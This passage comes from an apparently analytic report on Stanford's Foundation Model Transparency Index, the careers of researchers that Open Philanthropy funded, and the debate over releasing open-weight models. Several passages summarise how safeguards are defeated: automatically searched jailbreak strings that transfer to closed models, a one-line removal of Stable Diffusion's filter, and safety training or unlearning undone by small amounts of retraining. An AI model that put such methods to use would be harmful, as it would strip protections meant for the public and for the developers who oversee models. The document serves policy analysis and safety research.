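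Wan and colleagues think these pressures can't be the whole explanation, since IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into a model while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. They attribute the variation mainly to choices by individual companies. But disclosure is riskier for some companies than for others. IBM put the cost of its small Granite model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final round of initial training. A company that has spent far more to get ahead of its rivals probably has more to lose by explaining how. IBM also sells mainly to businesses, which may ask where a model's data came from before building on it.

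The index led companies to disclose information in at least one area where earlier promises had not. Sixteen companies had made promises to the Biden administration that included protecting their models' weights from theft. An earlier study, which some of the index team worked on, found that 11 of them had published nothing about this protection by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies described their protections. The two lists of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues report that some companies made new disclosures because of the index.

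### The objections from EleutherAI

Within days of the first edition, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) published a detailed critique of it, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, on the blog of the volunteer research group EleutherAI. They argued that the index measured how well a company documented a commercial product rather than how transparent it was.

The critics' main example was BLOOMZ, a multilingual model from a large international research project, led by Hugging Face, that aimed to develop a model in the open. BLOOMZ scored 53, one point below Meta's Llama 2, whose training data was secret. The critics rescored BLOOMZ at 85. They acknowledged that they had worked on the project or belonged to institutions that had, so their score is not neutral either.

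The critics attributed part of the gap to plain mistakes. For instance, the team had marked BLOOMZ down for missing information about who owned the computers used to train it, but that information was in a paper linked from the documentation. The critics also found more than ten questions that made no sense for a free research model. Anyone can download BLOOMZ without telling its creators, so they can't know what share of the applications built on it belongs to each sector of the economy.

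They also objected to the balance of the questions. By their count, releasing a model's weights and training data directly earned a company three points out of 100, although most researchers would consider these the core of transparency. OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, yet it received half the points for methods and half the points for basic facts about the model.

Another complaint was that the index mixed transparency with other good practices, since it gave points for describing possible harms and for having rules about acceptable use. Lambert and colleagues compared this with a gun maker handing out leaflets about firearm injuries, which may be good practice but doesn't make the company more transparent. They also feared that large companies would hire people to write documents that matched the index's questions, which small developers couldn't afford to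 do.

The index team replied, in correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, that releasing weights helps a developer earn six points, including those for a record of changes and a policy on retiring old versions. The critics found that GPT-4 had five of the six, although its weights were secret. The team also said it would give credit to any developer that stated it did not store or sell users' data, but this still penalises a project that never thought to say so.

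The first of these replies was weak, but later changes to the index dealt with some of the complaints. A company now has to publish its code and prompts to earn a point for reproducible tests, and developers that rent computing power can earn points for energy use without knowing how much they used. However, the team still leaves out universities and nonprofits because their practices differ from those of companies, which supports the critics' view that the index is really about corporate behaviour. This exclusion also means that Marin, the group's own attempt at fully open development, would not qualify for a score.

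Releasing a model's weights still directly earns only one point. Wan and colleagues defend the distinction between openness, defined as access to at least the weights, and transparency, which means access to information. The scores show why this distinction is useful. The five companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 and the other eight averaged 35, but most of that lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three open-weight companies, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged only 30. Writer scored 72 while keeping its weights private.

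The fear that large companies would use their money to get the top scores has not come true so far. Writer and AI21 Labs scored much higher than Google and Amazon, which are far larger, though effort does help a company's score. Almost every answer in IBM's report follows the format of the examples that the team sent out, but the answers still contain real information, such as the cost of its model. Tailoring answers to the index has therefore been more informative than the critics expected.

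### Disclosure scores and safety

The index measures disclosure rather than safety, and the team doesn't present a high score as a safety rating. A company earns a point for publishing the level of risk at which it would hold back a model, even if that level is recklessly high. Disclosing the water used in training counts as much as disclosing the results of risk tests. Only four of the 13 companies both tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, and only three published evidence that their safeguards work.

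The scores can still be compared with results from the group's own safety tests. The table covers the six companies with a figure in every column. The second column counts only the ten indicators on risks and on safeguards within the model, and the last two columns show the averages that FLI published in 2025.

| Company | FMTI, all 100 indicators | Ten on risks and safeguards | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench |
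|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Google | 41 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Companies that disclose more tend to have safer results. The rank correlation between the full index and AIR-Bench is 0.77, where 1 would mean both put the companies in the same order. With only six companies, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten. The ten indicators on risks and safeguards match the safety tests more closely than the full index does. The total can be misleading, since Google is ahead of OpenAI on the full index but has fewer than half as many points on those ten.

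Even a firm correlation wouldn't show that disclosure makes models safer, because a company with a large safety staff can both train its models to refuse harmful requests and write more about the risks. In some cases, the figures also cover different models. For example, the FMTI team scored xAI for Grok 3, while the HELM Safety results are for Grok 4. Both sets of safety tests mostly measure refusals, not dangerous abilities.

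The better argument that disclosure helps safety is that other people can look for mistakes when a company publishes its test results, its methods and the names of its outside testers. The most expensive models need this checking most, but Wan and colleagues found that the developers of those models were the most secretive about computing power.

### The group's part in disclosure rules

In June 2023, before the first index, Bommasani, Klyman, Liang and a colleague graded ten developers against 12 requirements in a draft of the EU AI Act, with up to four points for each. They switched to yes-or-no questions for the index because these left less room for subjective judgement, though they also captured less detail.

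Wan and colleagues state that the EU incorporated the 2023 index into the transparency requirements of its AI Act, and that members of the US Congress incorporated it into a proposed Foundation Model Transparency Act. The EU claim is consistent with the dates, since the EU adopted its law in 2024. But this is the team's own account of its influence, and they don't identify which requirements came from the index. The index also scores companies on public disclosure, while Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act requires little public disclosure from model developers.

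The Act does require developers to publish a summary of their training data, the subject on which they have scored worst. The requirement took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026, so the 2025 scores came too early to reflect it. The team wrote some of its new indicators to match the EU's template for the summary. If scores for training data rise in a later edition, much of the increase will be due to the law.

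The clearest personal link is to the EU's code of practice, which sets out one way for developers to comply with the Act. Bommasani was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote it. The code encourages companies to consider publishing their documentation, which fits the aims of the index, but how much of the code he wrote is unknown. Companies that have signed the code, including xAI, which signed only part of it, scored 11 points higher in 2025 than those that haven't. Without IBM, the difference is four points, and Wan and colleagues doubt that the code had affected disclosure yet.

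Members of the group helped write a June 2025 report on frontier AI policy that California Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. Bommasani is the first of its 23 authors, who also include Liang and Alexander Wan. In September, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employee whistleblowers.

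Newsom had asked for the California report, so it probably had some influence on SB 53. It is harder to credit the index, because the report had many authors from outside the group and only the people who drafted the law could say where a particular clause came from. There is better evidence that the report influenced the index on whistleblowers and incident reports. The index had no indicators on either subject in 2023, and when Wan and colleagues added them in 2025, they cited the report among their reasons.

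## Where the funded students and postdocs went

Bommasani was Liang's doctoral student when he led the first edition of the FMTI, and he now works mainly on AI policy. Open Philanthropy hoped its money would start careers like this. Its first goal in 2017 was to build a pipeline of younger researchers, and when it renewed the grant in 2021, it specified that it wanted them "to work on AI alignment".

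In its account of the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy did not name the three graduate students it expected to support, so outsiders can't trace where those students went. The best substitute is a list of students and postdocs who worked on robustness in or alongside the group, plus Bommasani from the later work.

| Person | Place in the group | Latest known post | Main work there |
|---|---|---|---|
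| Jacob Steinhardt | Doctoral student | Associate professor, Berkeley; head of Transluce | Understanding and testing advanced models |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Doctoral student | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | Why models fail; safety of AI agents |
| Pang Wei Koh | Doctoral student | Assistant professor, University of Washington | Reliable and useful AI |
| Robin Jia | Doctoral student | Assistant professor, University of Southern California (USC) | Understanding language models |
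| Tatsunori Hashimoto | Postdoc | Assistant professor, Stanford | Robustness; training and measuring language models |
| Rishi Bommasani | Doctoral student | Senior research scholar, Stanford HAI | AI policy |
| Shiori Sagawa | Doctoral student | Research scientist, OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| Sang Michael Xie | Doctoral student | Researcher, OpenAI | Synthetic data and reinforcement learning |
| Ananya Kumar | Doctoral student | Research lead, Meta | Building language models |
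| Dimitris Tsipras | Early-career researcher | Probably OpenAI (2024) | Not disclosed |
| Shibani Santurkar | Postdoc | OpenAI (2023) | "Safe and reliable" models |

Six of the eleven are at universities. The other five went to companies, and all five appear to have worked at OpenAI at some point. Xie joined OpenAI from Meta, while Ananya Kumar left OpenAI for Meta in November 2025, according to The Org's *Ananya Kumar*.

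### What counts as safety research

Whether this is a pipeline into AI safety depends on how one sorts the jobs. A reasonable rule is to take each person's main work at their latest known post, as they or their institution describe it, and put it under one of these headings:

- **Safety research:** the main aim is to stop AI systems from failing or doing harm, and work on reliability counts.
- **Evaluation:** the person measures models, or grades and helps write rules for the companies that build them.
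- **General machine learning:** the person studies or improves models without a particular safety aim.
- **Capability work at a company:** the person makes the company's models better at tasks.

Anyone whose work is undisclosed is classified as "unknown". A stricter rule would count people as safety researchers only if evidence from 2024 or later shows that they name safety, rather than reliability, as a main aim.

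| Heading | Broad rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 6 (Steinhardt, Raghunathan, Koh, Jia, Hashimoto, Santurkar) | 2 (Steinhardt, Raghunathan) |
| Evaluation | 1 (Bommasani) | 1 (Bommasani) |
| General machine learning | 0 | 3 (Koh, Jia, Hashimoto) |
| Capability work at a company | 2 (Ananya Kumar, Xie) | 2 (Ananya Kumar, Xie) |
| Unknown | 2 (Sagawa, Tsipras) | 3 (Sagawa, Tsipras, Santurkar) |

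Steinhardt runs Transluce, a nonprofit that builds public tools for understanding and debugging AI systems, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*. His interests, according to MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*, include controlling and monitoring AI systems, safeguards against attack, and "misalignment science". He is the only one of the eleven who clearly lists misalignment among his subjects, so if only the alignment work that Open Philanthropy mentioned in 2021 counts, as few as one of them may qualify.

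Raghunathan has extended the group's early work on attacks to current models. The recent projects on her home page include tests of whether AI agents behave safely and studies of how defences added late in training fail against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

The two rules give different results for Koh, Jia and Hashimoto. On his home page, *Pang Wei Koh*, Koh says his group wants to make AI "more useful, responsible, and reliable", with benefits such as faster scientific discovery and wider access to medical advice. Jia's page, *Robin Jia*, also mentions reliability, but USC Marshall's *Robin Jia* describes his focus as understanding large language models scientifically. A model that gives dependable medical advice is safer in an ordinary sense, but Open Philanthropy funded the field because it was concerned about catastrophes.

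Hashimoto is even harder to classify. In Stanford HAI's *Tatsunori Hashimoto*, he says he uses "robustness and worst-case performance as a lens" on problems in machine learning. But dblp's publication list, *Tatsunori B. Hashimoto*, includes a 2025 paper with Liang and others on test-time scaling (letting a model compute for longer to get better answers) and a 2026 paper on automating AI research. Both subjects are closer to capabilities than to robustness. He could equally go under evaluation, because Open Philanthropy has given him two large grants for measuring what models can do.

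### The five who went to companies

Ananya Kumar and Sang Michael Xie are the clearest cases of capability work. At OpenAI, Ananya Kumar worked on the reinforcement learning behind o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and later co-led the research for GPT-4.1. Xie's page lists his interests as new capabilities, such as agents, and "using AI for AI", which includes algorithms for self-improvement.

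A former student from the group Open Philanthropy funded is now interested in using AI to improve AI. This is awkward for Open Philanthropy, which in 2023 was looking for early warning of AI agents that could greatly speed up technological research. People who spent years studying why models break may still make a company's products safer, even in a job that isn't about safety, but nothing public shows whether that has happened here.

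Sagawa's home page, *Shiori Sagawa*, lists her job at OpenAI but not what she works on, and its latest papers are from 2023. Neither her research as a student nor the fact that OpenAI sells AI models is enough to tell whether she now does safety or capability work.

The five of the eleven who now hold faculty posts may matter more to a pipeline than the five at companies, because professors train other people. In 2017 Dewey listed professors who can host students among the field's needs. Their students could outnumber them several times over within a decade, though not all of those students will work on safety. Of the four undergraduate and master's students Xie lists as having mentored at Stanford, two went on to doctorates elsewhere, one joined a drug-discovery company and one became a software engineer.

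### Open Philanthropy's later grants to the same people

At least five of the eleven received their own grants from Open Philanthropy. The awards to Tsipras, Santurkar, Jia and Hashimoto described earlier total $3,783,729. Open Philanthropy also gave the University of California, Berkeley $87,829 for Raghunathan's postdoctoral research on robustness, and later gave Carnegie Mellon $343,235 over three years for her work on adversarial examples. Together, the five people's grants total $4,214,793, more than the $2,837,600 of Liang's two general grants, although Hashimoto accounts for two-thirds of the larger sum.

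Raghunathan also held an Open Philanthropy fellowship as a student, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan*, so the funder chose to support her as a student, postdoc and professor. This is a much more definite judgement than anything in its announcement of Liang's renewal. It suggests that its staff thought the pipeline had produced at least one person worth backing repeatedly.

Jia's $320,000 award was in line with Open Philanthropy's grants to robustness researchers outside the group. The funder recommended $330,000 each for Zico Kolter, who had worked on the rival certificates, and Dawn Song at Berkeley. Cihang Xie, an early-career researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, got $265,000. Jia evidently met the standard that Open Philanthropy applied to robustness researchers in general, so his grant doesn't show that it valued training under Liang over training elsewhere.

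Using a funder's later grants to judge its earlier ones is also somewhat circular. If Open Philanthropy was wrong in 2017 to think robustness research would help with catastrophic risks, it may have repeated the mistake in 2021. Steinhardt's career has a similar problem as evidence, because he once worked for Open Philanthropy, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt*.

Awards from other funders are a somewhat more independent check. Schmidt Sciences gave early-career fellowships to Raghunathan in 2022, Steinhardt in 2023 and Koh in 2024 (Schmidt Sciences, *Pang Wei Koh*). Schmidt Sciences has also supported Liang, so it may share some of Open Philanthropy's preferences, but it had no earlier decision about these students to defend.

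### Tsipras and Santurkar

Tsipras and Santurkar's work moved far from the stated purpose of their grants in three years. Both earned their doctorates at MIT under Aleksander Mądry, a leading researcher on adversarial examples. Santurkar's page, *Shibani Santurkar*, lists several robustness papers they wrote together from 2018 onwards, including one arguing that robustness and accuracy can conflict. Their August 2021 grants were to continue this research at Stanford for three years.

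Much of their later work was evaluation. Tsipras worked on HELM, which did not test models with deliberate attacks. Santurkar worked with Durmus, Liang, Hashimoto and others on *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. The typical gap between the models and a group was about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the researchers told a model which group to imitate. The models reflected the views of some groups, such as widowed people and those over 65, especially poorly.

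This partly continued their earlier work. In 2020 the two had published a critique of ImageNet, the standard test for image classifiers, and their 2021 benchmark, BREEDS, tested how classifiers cope with unfamiliar subgroups. Like the group DRO work, the opinion study was about groups that a model serves badly. But it did not involve attacking a model, so it did not fit the description in the grant.

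By August 2023, two years after an award meant to last three years, Santurkar was at OpenAI, "building safe and reliable machine learning models", according to OpenAI Forum's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. Her home page does not name a current employer. Tsipras had very probably joined OpenAI by 2024, because a list of his publications, *Dimitris Tsipras*, includes the company's system card for o1 from that year. A system card reports a model's safety tests, but it can also list people who built the model as authors, so his name on it doesn't show whether he worked on testing or building o1.

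These two grants did badly if the goal was three years of research on adversarial examples, but rather better, at least until 2023, if it was to keep two able people working on how models fail. People funded as part of a talent pipeline are supposed to move on, and an AI company is one of the places where a safety researcher might be most useful. Open Philanthropy published no follow-up that would show which result it wanted.

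### What the careers would have been without the grants

Several of the eleven were interested in these problems before Open Philanthropy could have influenced them. Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 agenda for the field. Jia and Liang presented their work on adversarial examples for reading comprehension in September 2017, two months after the first grant's term began, so they must have done most of it earlier. Before his doctorate, Ananya Kumar worked at DeepMind on machine learning safety and other subjects. Tsipras was studying adversarial robustness at MIT in 2020, the year before his grant, according to Facebook Research's *Dimitris Tsipras*.

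Raghunathan is a better case for the pipeline. She finished her first degree in 2016, according to TWIML AI's *Aditi Raghunathan*, and was working on certificates in the first year of the grant. Sagawa changed direction more sharply, having worked on bacteria and proteins before she came to Stanford. Her group DRO paper acknowledges the Open Philanthropy award. She may well be the clearest example of someone the group drew into the subject, but the record ends when she joins OpenAI.

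The choice of names also affects the result. People who wrote well-known papers are easier to trace and more likely to have become professors, while someone who left research after one paper would probably be missing. The table leaves out Erik Jones and Fereshte Khani, who also wrote robustness papers with Liang. It also leaves out more recent members such as Sarah Cen, a former postdoc now at Carnegie Mellon who has worked on AI accountability (Yale FDS, *Sarah Cen*), and Yann Dubois, a former doctoral student of Liang and Hashimoto who went to OpenAI. Of these two, probably only Cen would improve the count.

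Eleven people are also too few to give a reliable percentage. Even if they were a random sample of everyone who might pass through such a group, six safety researchers out of eleven would be consistent with a true share between about 23% and 83%. Under the strict rule, the range is about 2% to 52%.

A fair test would compare the funded students and postdocs with similar researchers whom Open Philanthropy didn't fund, but no such comparison exists. Kolter's and Song's students would be natural candidates, but Open Philanthropy was funding robustness research there too. Hadi Salman, who was outside Liang's group, is an informal comparison. He worked on robustness at Microsoft and then, like Tsipras and Santurkar, did his doctorate under Mądry. He describes himself on his home page, *Hadi Salman*, as a research lead at OpenAI, "working on advancing the frontier of large language models". He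 is only one person, but his career suggests that OpenAI was hiring robustness researchers whether or not they had worked in Liang's group.

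## The case for open-weight models and the objections to it

Liang argues for models that anyone can download, though several of his former students and postdocs have gone to OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its best models secret. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk, the concern behind Open Philanthropy's grants, think that open-weight models could become very dangerous. If they are right, Liang's advocacy may have undone some of the good that his safety research did.

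### Liang's position from 2022 to 2026

In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues warned in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that a single developer could do great harm by releasing an unsafe model. They wanted developers to widen access in stages, from trusted colleagues to researchers who applied for it and finally to the public. Before each step, some time should pass and the model should meet a safety standard. A review board with members from universities, companies and civil society would assess the researchers' applications, but the developer would make the final decision. Liang and his colleagues wrote that releasing every model might be acceptable in 2022, but "it may not be in the future".

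A month later Liang and Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who had worked on that proposal, condemned Yannic Kilcher's use of a model called GPT-4chan. Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, had trained it on posts from the forum 4chan, then let it write more than 30,000 posts there without revealing that a machine had written them. The Gradient (2022) dates their statement to 21 June, and about 360 people had signed it by early July. Liang and Reich accepted that a researcher might have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it.

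In June 2023 Stanford HAI (2023) asked the US government to encourage research on guardrails for open models. That December Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) went further in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, urging governments to support open models and to avoid rules that would burden developers of open models more than other developers. Sayash Kapoor is a researcher at Princeton, and Liang was the last of the ten authors. *Science* published a version of the paper in October 2024. By then a longer paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), had set out a method for judging the risks.

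Liang could consistently hold both positions, since he was advising developers on voluntary norms in 2022 and governments on law in 2023. But he and his colleagues had shifted the burden of proof between the two years, first treating uncertainty about future models as a reason for caution and then treating the lack of evidence of harm as a reason not to restrict anyone.

The 2022 proposal is the best guide to Liang's own opinions, because he was the first of only four authors. The 2024 paper has 25 authors, five of them at Stanford. Others worked at Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, which all have some stake in openness. Liang and four co-authors also signed a shorter blog post presenting the paper, so he evidently stands behind its main argument, but nobody can attribute a particular sentence to him. In the 2023 brief, he and his colleagues named Together AI among the companies that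 often release open models. Its biographical note on Liang gives his Stanford posts but doesn't mention that he co-founded the company.

Liang's main contribution to openness since 2024 has been Marin. In a Harvard lecture titled *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) classifies Marin as open source and the main models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek as only open-weight.

### Power, research and scrutiny

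The first argument for open weights is that they spread power. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change its behaviour, rather than leaving the developer to decide alone what the model may do. Bommasani and colleagues also feared that a few closed developers would control the markets for products built on their models.

Open weights have clearly given more people power over how they use AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, which a model on a company's servers could not provide. Control over which models people build on has also shifted toward China. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese models.

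Power over making the models has spread much less. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. They also thought open models were unlikely to reduce the market power of the few companies that supply chips and computing power. People who build on open models therefore still depend on large developers to keep releasing them.

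Another premise is that outsiders need the weights to do safety research. The group itself had to drop calibration from HELM because the test needs probabilities that many companies hide. Anyone running an open model can see them. Closed developers also retire old models, so other researchers can't repeat experiments on them.

Open weights help researchers find weaknesses in models, but attackers can benefit too. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers used the weights of two open models to search automatically for strings of text that make a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have. Both developers and potential attackers learned of this serious weakness.

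Seger and colleagues thought vetted researchers could do much of this work without public release. A developer could let them download the weights privately or retrain the model through a special service. Liang and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2022, with the weights staying on the developer's machines. Under either plan, a company could favour researchers who were unlikely to embarrass it. Privately shared weights can also leak, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, but the weights were circulating publicly within about a week.

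The argument that open-weight models allow more scrutiny has weakened since 2023. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that open developers scored about 20 points higher than closed ones in the first Foundation Model Transparency Index. Open developers were still ahead in 2025, but mostly because of IBM and AI21 Labs. Outsiders also learn little about a model's training data from its weights, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged.

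Some advocates of open models ask for hard evidence of harm, but the evidence for economic benefits is mostly an analogy with open-source software. Bommasani and colleagues cited a European Commission estimate that about €1 billion of investment in open-source software had added €65–95 billion to the European economy. Kapoor and colleagues conceded that the corresponding benefits of open models were largely undocumented.

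### How the marginal risk framework works

Marginal risk is the harm that releasing a model adds to what people could already do:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the weights − risk if it does not

An open model that explains how a dangerous virus spreads adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues divided the assessment of added risk into six steps, borrowed partly from computer security. The table shows how they applied these steps in early 2024 to the use of open models to find flaws in software.

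| Step | Finding flaws in software |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals, small groups or states use a model to look for flaws they can attack |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automatic tools, such as programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until it fails |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Organisations use several layers of security, run the same tools themselves and pay outsiders to report flaws |
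| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding at this with an open model |
| 5. Consider new defences | Defenders can use models too, and Google already does so |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to good tools and invest in them, and better models don't greatly favour attackers |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The fourth step compares open models with closed ones as well as with older tools. A company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, but it can't easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from an engineer doing so legitimately. The advantage of keeping this kind of model closed was therefore smaller than it seemed.

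The framework doesn't always support open release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular victims, people without technical skills could use those models, and the software ran on an ordinary laptop. Bommasani and colleagues had made the same exception in 2023. They noted that licensing only the most expensive models wouldn't cover these image models, which take far less computing power to train.

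For most other threats, they thought governments would do better to intervene at a later step. Someone planning a biological attack still has to make the pathogen in a laboratory, so screening people who order genetic material may help more. A scam email does most of its damage through the malicious software attached to it, which email filters and operating systems can block.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They judged that one of these, Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, gave no evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong.

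They acknowledged that the framework doesn't weigh a model's risks against its benefits, so it can't by itself settle whether to release the model, and that it doesn't cover threats nobody has thought of. They also set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. Open Philanthropy may well have cared most about those scenarios, so even a favourable result leaves out a large part of its concerns.

### Release cannot be undone

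Seger and colleagues wrote the fullest case against openly releasing the most capable models. Many of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far, and that the models of 2023 arguably weren't capable enough for the worst misuse. They worried about models "likely to be developed in the near future". Kapoor, Liang and their co-authors mainly assessed the evidence on models that already existed, so much of the disagreement between the two groups was about timing.

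Both sides agreed that a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. An example with invented figures shows why this matters. A model is worth 10 a year to society if anyone can download it, and 5 a year if it is available only through the developer's online service. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and does damage of 100 in every year it is in use, so the expected damage is 5 a year. After one year, everyone learns whether it is dangerous. If it is, the developer can shut down the service but can't retrieve the downloaded copies.

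| Policy | Year 1 | Years 2 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights at once | 10 − 5 = 5 | 4 × (10 − 5) = 20 | 25 |
| Offer only the online service | 5 − 5 = 0 | 95% × 4 × 5 = 19 | 19 |
| Offer the service for a year, then release the weights if the model is safe | 5 − 5 = 0 | 95% × 4 × 10 = 38 | 38 |

In this example, immediate release is better than a permanent online service because its extra benefits are worth more than the damage the service would avoid. If the chance of danger were above 10%, immediate release would do more harm than good. Staged release, which both Liang in 2022 and Seger and colleagues recommended, is the best of the three, but only because the example assumes that a year on the service reveals the danger. In reality, that year might not reveal it, since an attacker can retrain a downloaded model in ways the service would block.

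At least one developer of open models, the Chinese company Z.ai, has tried staged release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company released its GLM-5.3 model in stages because of the risk of misuse. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled conditions, then opened an online service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai staff helped write the paper, so this is the company's own account of its conduct.

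### Safeguards can be removed

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate filters. Someone with the weights can remove both. Seger and colleagues reported that deleting one line of code disables the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image model.

Retraining a language model takes more skill, but not much money. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent $1.7–3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, while anyone could run it for at most a few cents per request. Tse and colleagues point out that once a skilled team has stripped out a model's safeguards and put the result online, people without those skills can download it.

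Kapoor and colleagues replied that closed models are not secure either. Users can write prompts that get around their safeguards, and some companies let customers retrain the models through an online service, which can also weaken the safeguards. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, though, the company can inspect the data a customer sends for retraining and close the customer's account.

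Research since then has mostly strengthened the objection. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and harmless examples sometimes weaken it by accident. Developers have also tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers defeated some of the best of these methods by retraining the models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

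The most promising remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Models trained this way resist malicious retraining much better and do just as well at unrelated tasks. However, they can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies in a prompt. Researchers also don't yet know exactly which texts produce which abilities. A project like Marin could let outsiders check that it had filtered its data. But a fully open project also publishes its recipe, so a well-funded attacker could put the missing material back and train the model again. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that hostile actors might use open data and code this way.

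Software developers face a version of the same problem, and openness has generally worked well for them. Many people look for flaws in open software, and a developer can usually fix a flaw completely and send the repair to users automatically. Seger and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to AI, because nobody understands the inside of a large model well enough to fix its flaws as completely. Attackers will certainly reject an update that makes a model refuse more requests, and other users may too.

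### Small risks can add up

Marginal risk depends on the baseline. Each release may add little risk compared with the models already available, but the total added since before anyone released a capable model can still be large. Suppose the chance of a serious attack starts at 1% a year, and developers may release any model that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points. Ten such releases could triple the chance to 3% a year.

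*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper, reports that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use for marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline might be the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes a similar danger, in which companies relax their precautions because a rival has done so, and each step may be too small for anyone to notice. GovAI concluded that companies shouldn't treat this reasoning as best practice without much more analysis and public debate.

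*Marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also makes a moral objection. It argues that "everyone else is doing it" is not an acceptable excuse for endangering people's lives, and that developers should agree with one another not to build such models.

This objection applies only to one way of using the framework. Bommasani and colleagues suggested search engines as a possible baseline, which would count the contribution of every language model, and Kapoor and colleagues allowed for other comparisons. But developers have an incentive to choose the most flattering comparison. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved the release of its open model GPT-OSS partly because its closed models were more capable. An attacker can't freely retrain those closed models, so their existence doesn't show that an open model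 adds little risk.

A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because withholding a model protects nobody if ten equally capable ones are already online. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, adds that fixed standards could put a careful company at a disadvantage while less careful ones carry on. As a sensible compromise, Tse and colleagues recommend judging each release by the risk it adds, while periodically reviewing whether the accumulated risk calls for a stricter threshold.

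### Missing studies are weak evidence of safety

Liang and his co-authors were right that the evidence of marginal risk was thin in 2023 and 2024. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which people with a language model were not significantly better at finding the information for a biological attack than people with only the internet. Other studies had shown that models could give dangerous information, but had not checked whether that information was already easy to find.

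Thin evidence can mean that the risk is low or that nobody has measured it properly. A long period without a disaster doesn't settle the question either. If disasters occur at random at a constant rate, three years without one are consistent, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to about one a year. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that the weak evidence did not mean open models posed no risk, but they wanted better research before governments imposed restrictions. Whether waiting is wise depends on how soon the research arrives and how fast models improve in the meantime.

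Tse and colleagues report that scientists have retrained open models for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with other models, the kind of study Kapoor and colleagues had asked for. They also report that the gap between what a model will do with its safeguards and what it can do without them grows as models get larger. But they write that even in late 2026, most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools. The group's demand for evidence of marginal risk is therefore still reasonable and, after almost three years, still largely unmet.

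Tse and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by setting a lower risk threshold for open models. A model that would be safe enough on a company's servers may be too dangerous to release openly, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of any model that crosses certain limits, such as a limit on how much it can help with biological weapons. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes levels of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Both proposals put the burden of proof on the developer, as Liang's proposal did in 2022.

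### Open models in 2026

Open models have come much closer to the best closed ones. Mozilla cites an estimate by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, that open models are about four months behind on average. Mozilla's own calculation, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, gives 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and has an interest in reporting a small gap, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

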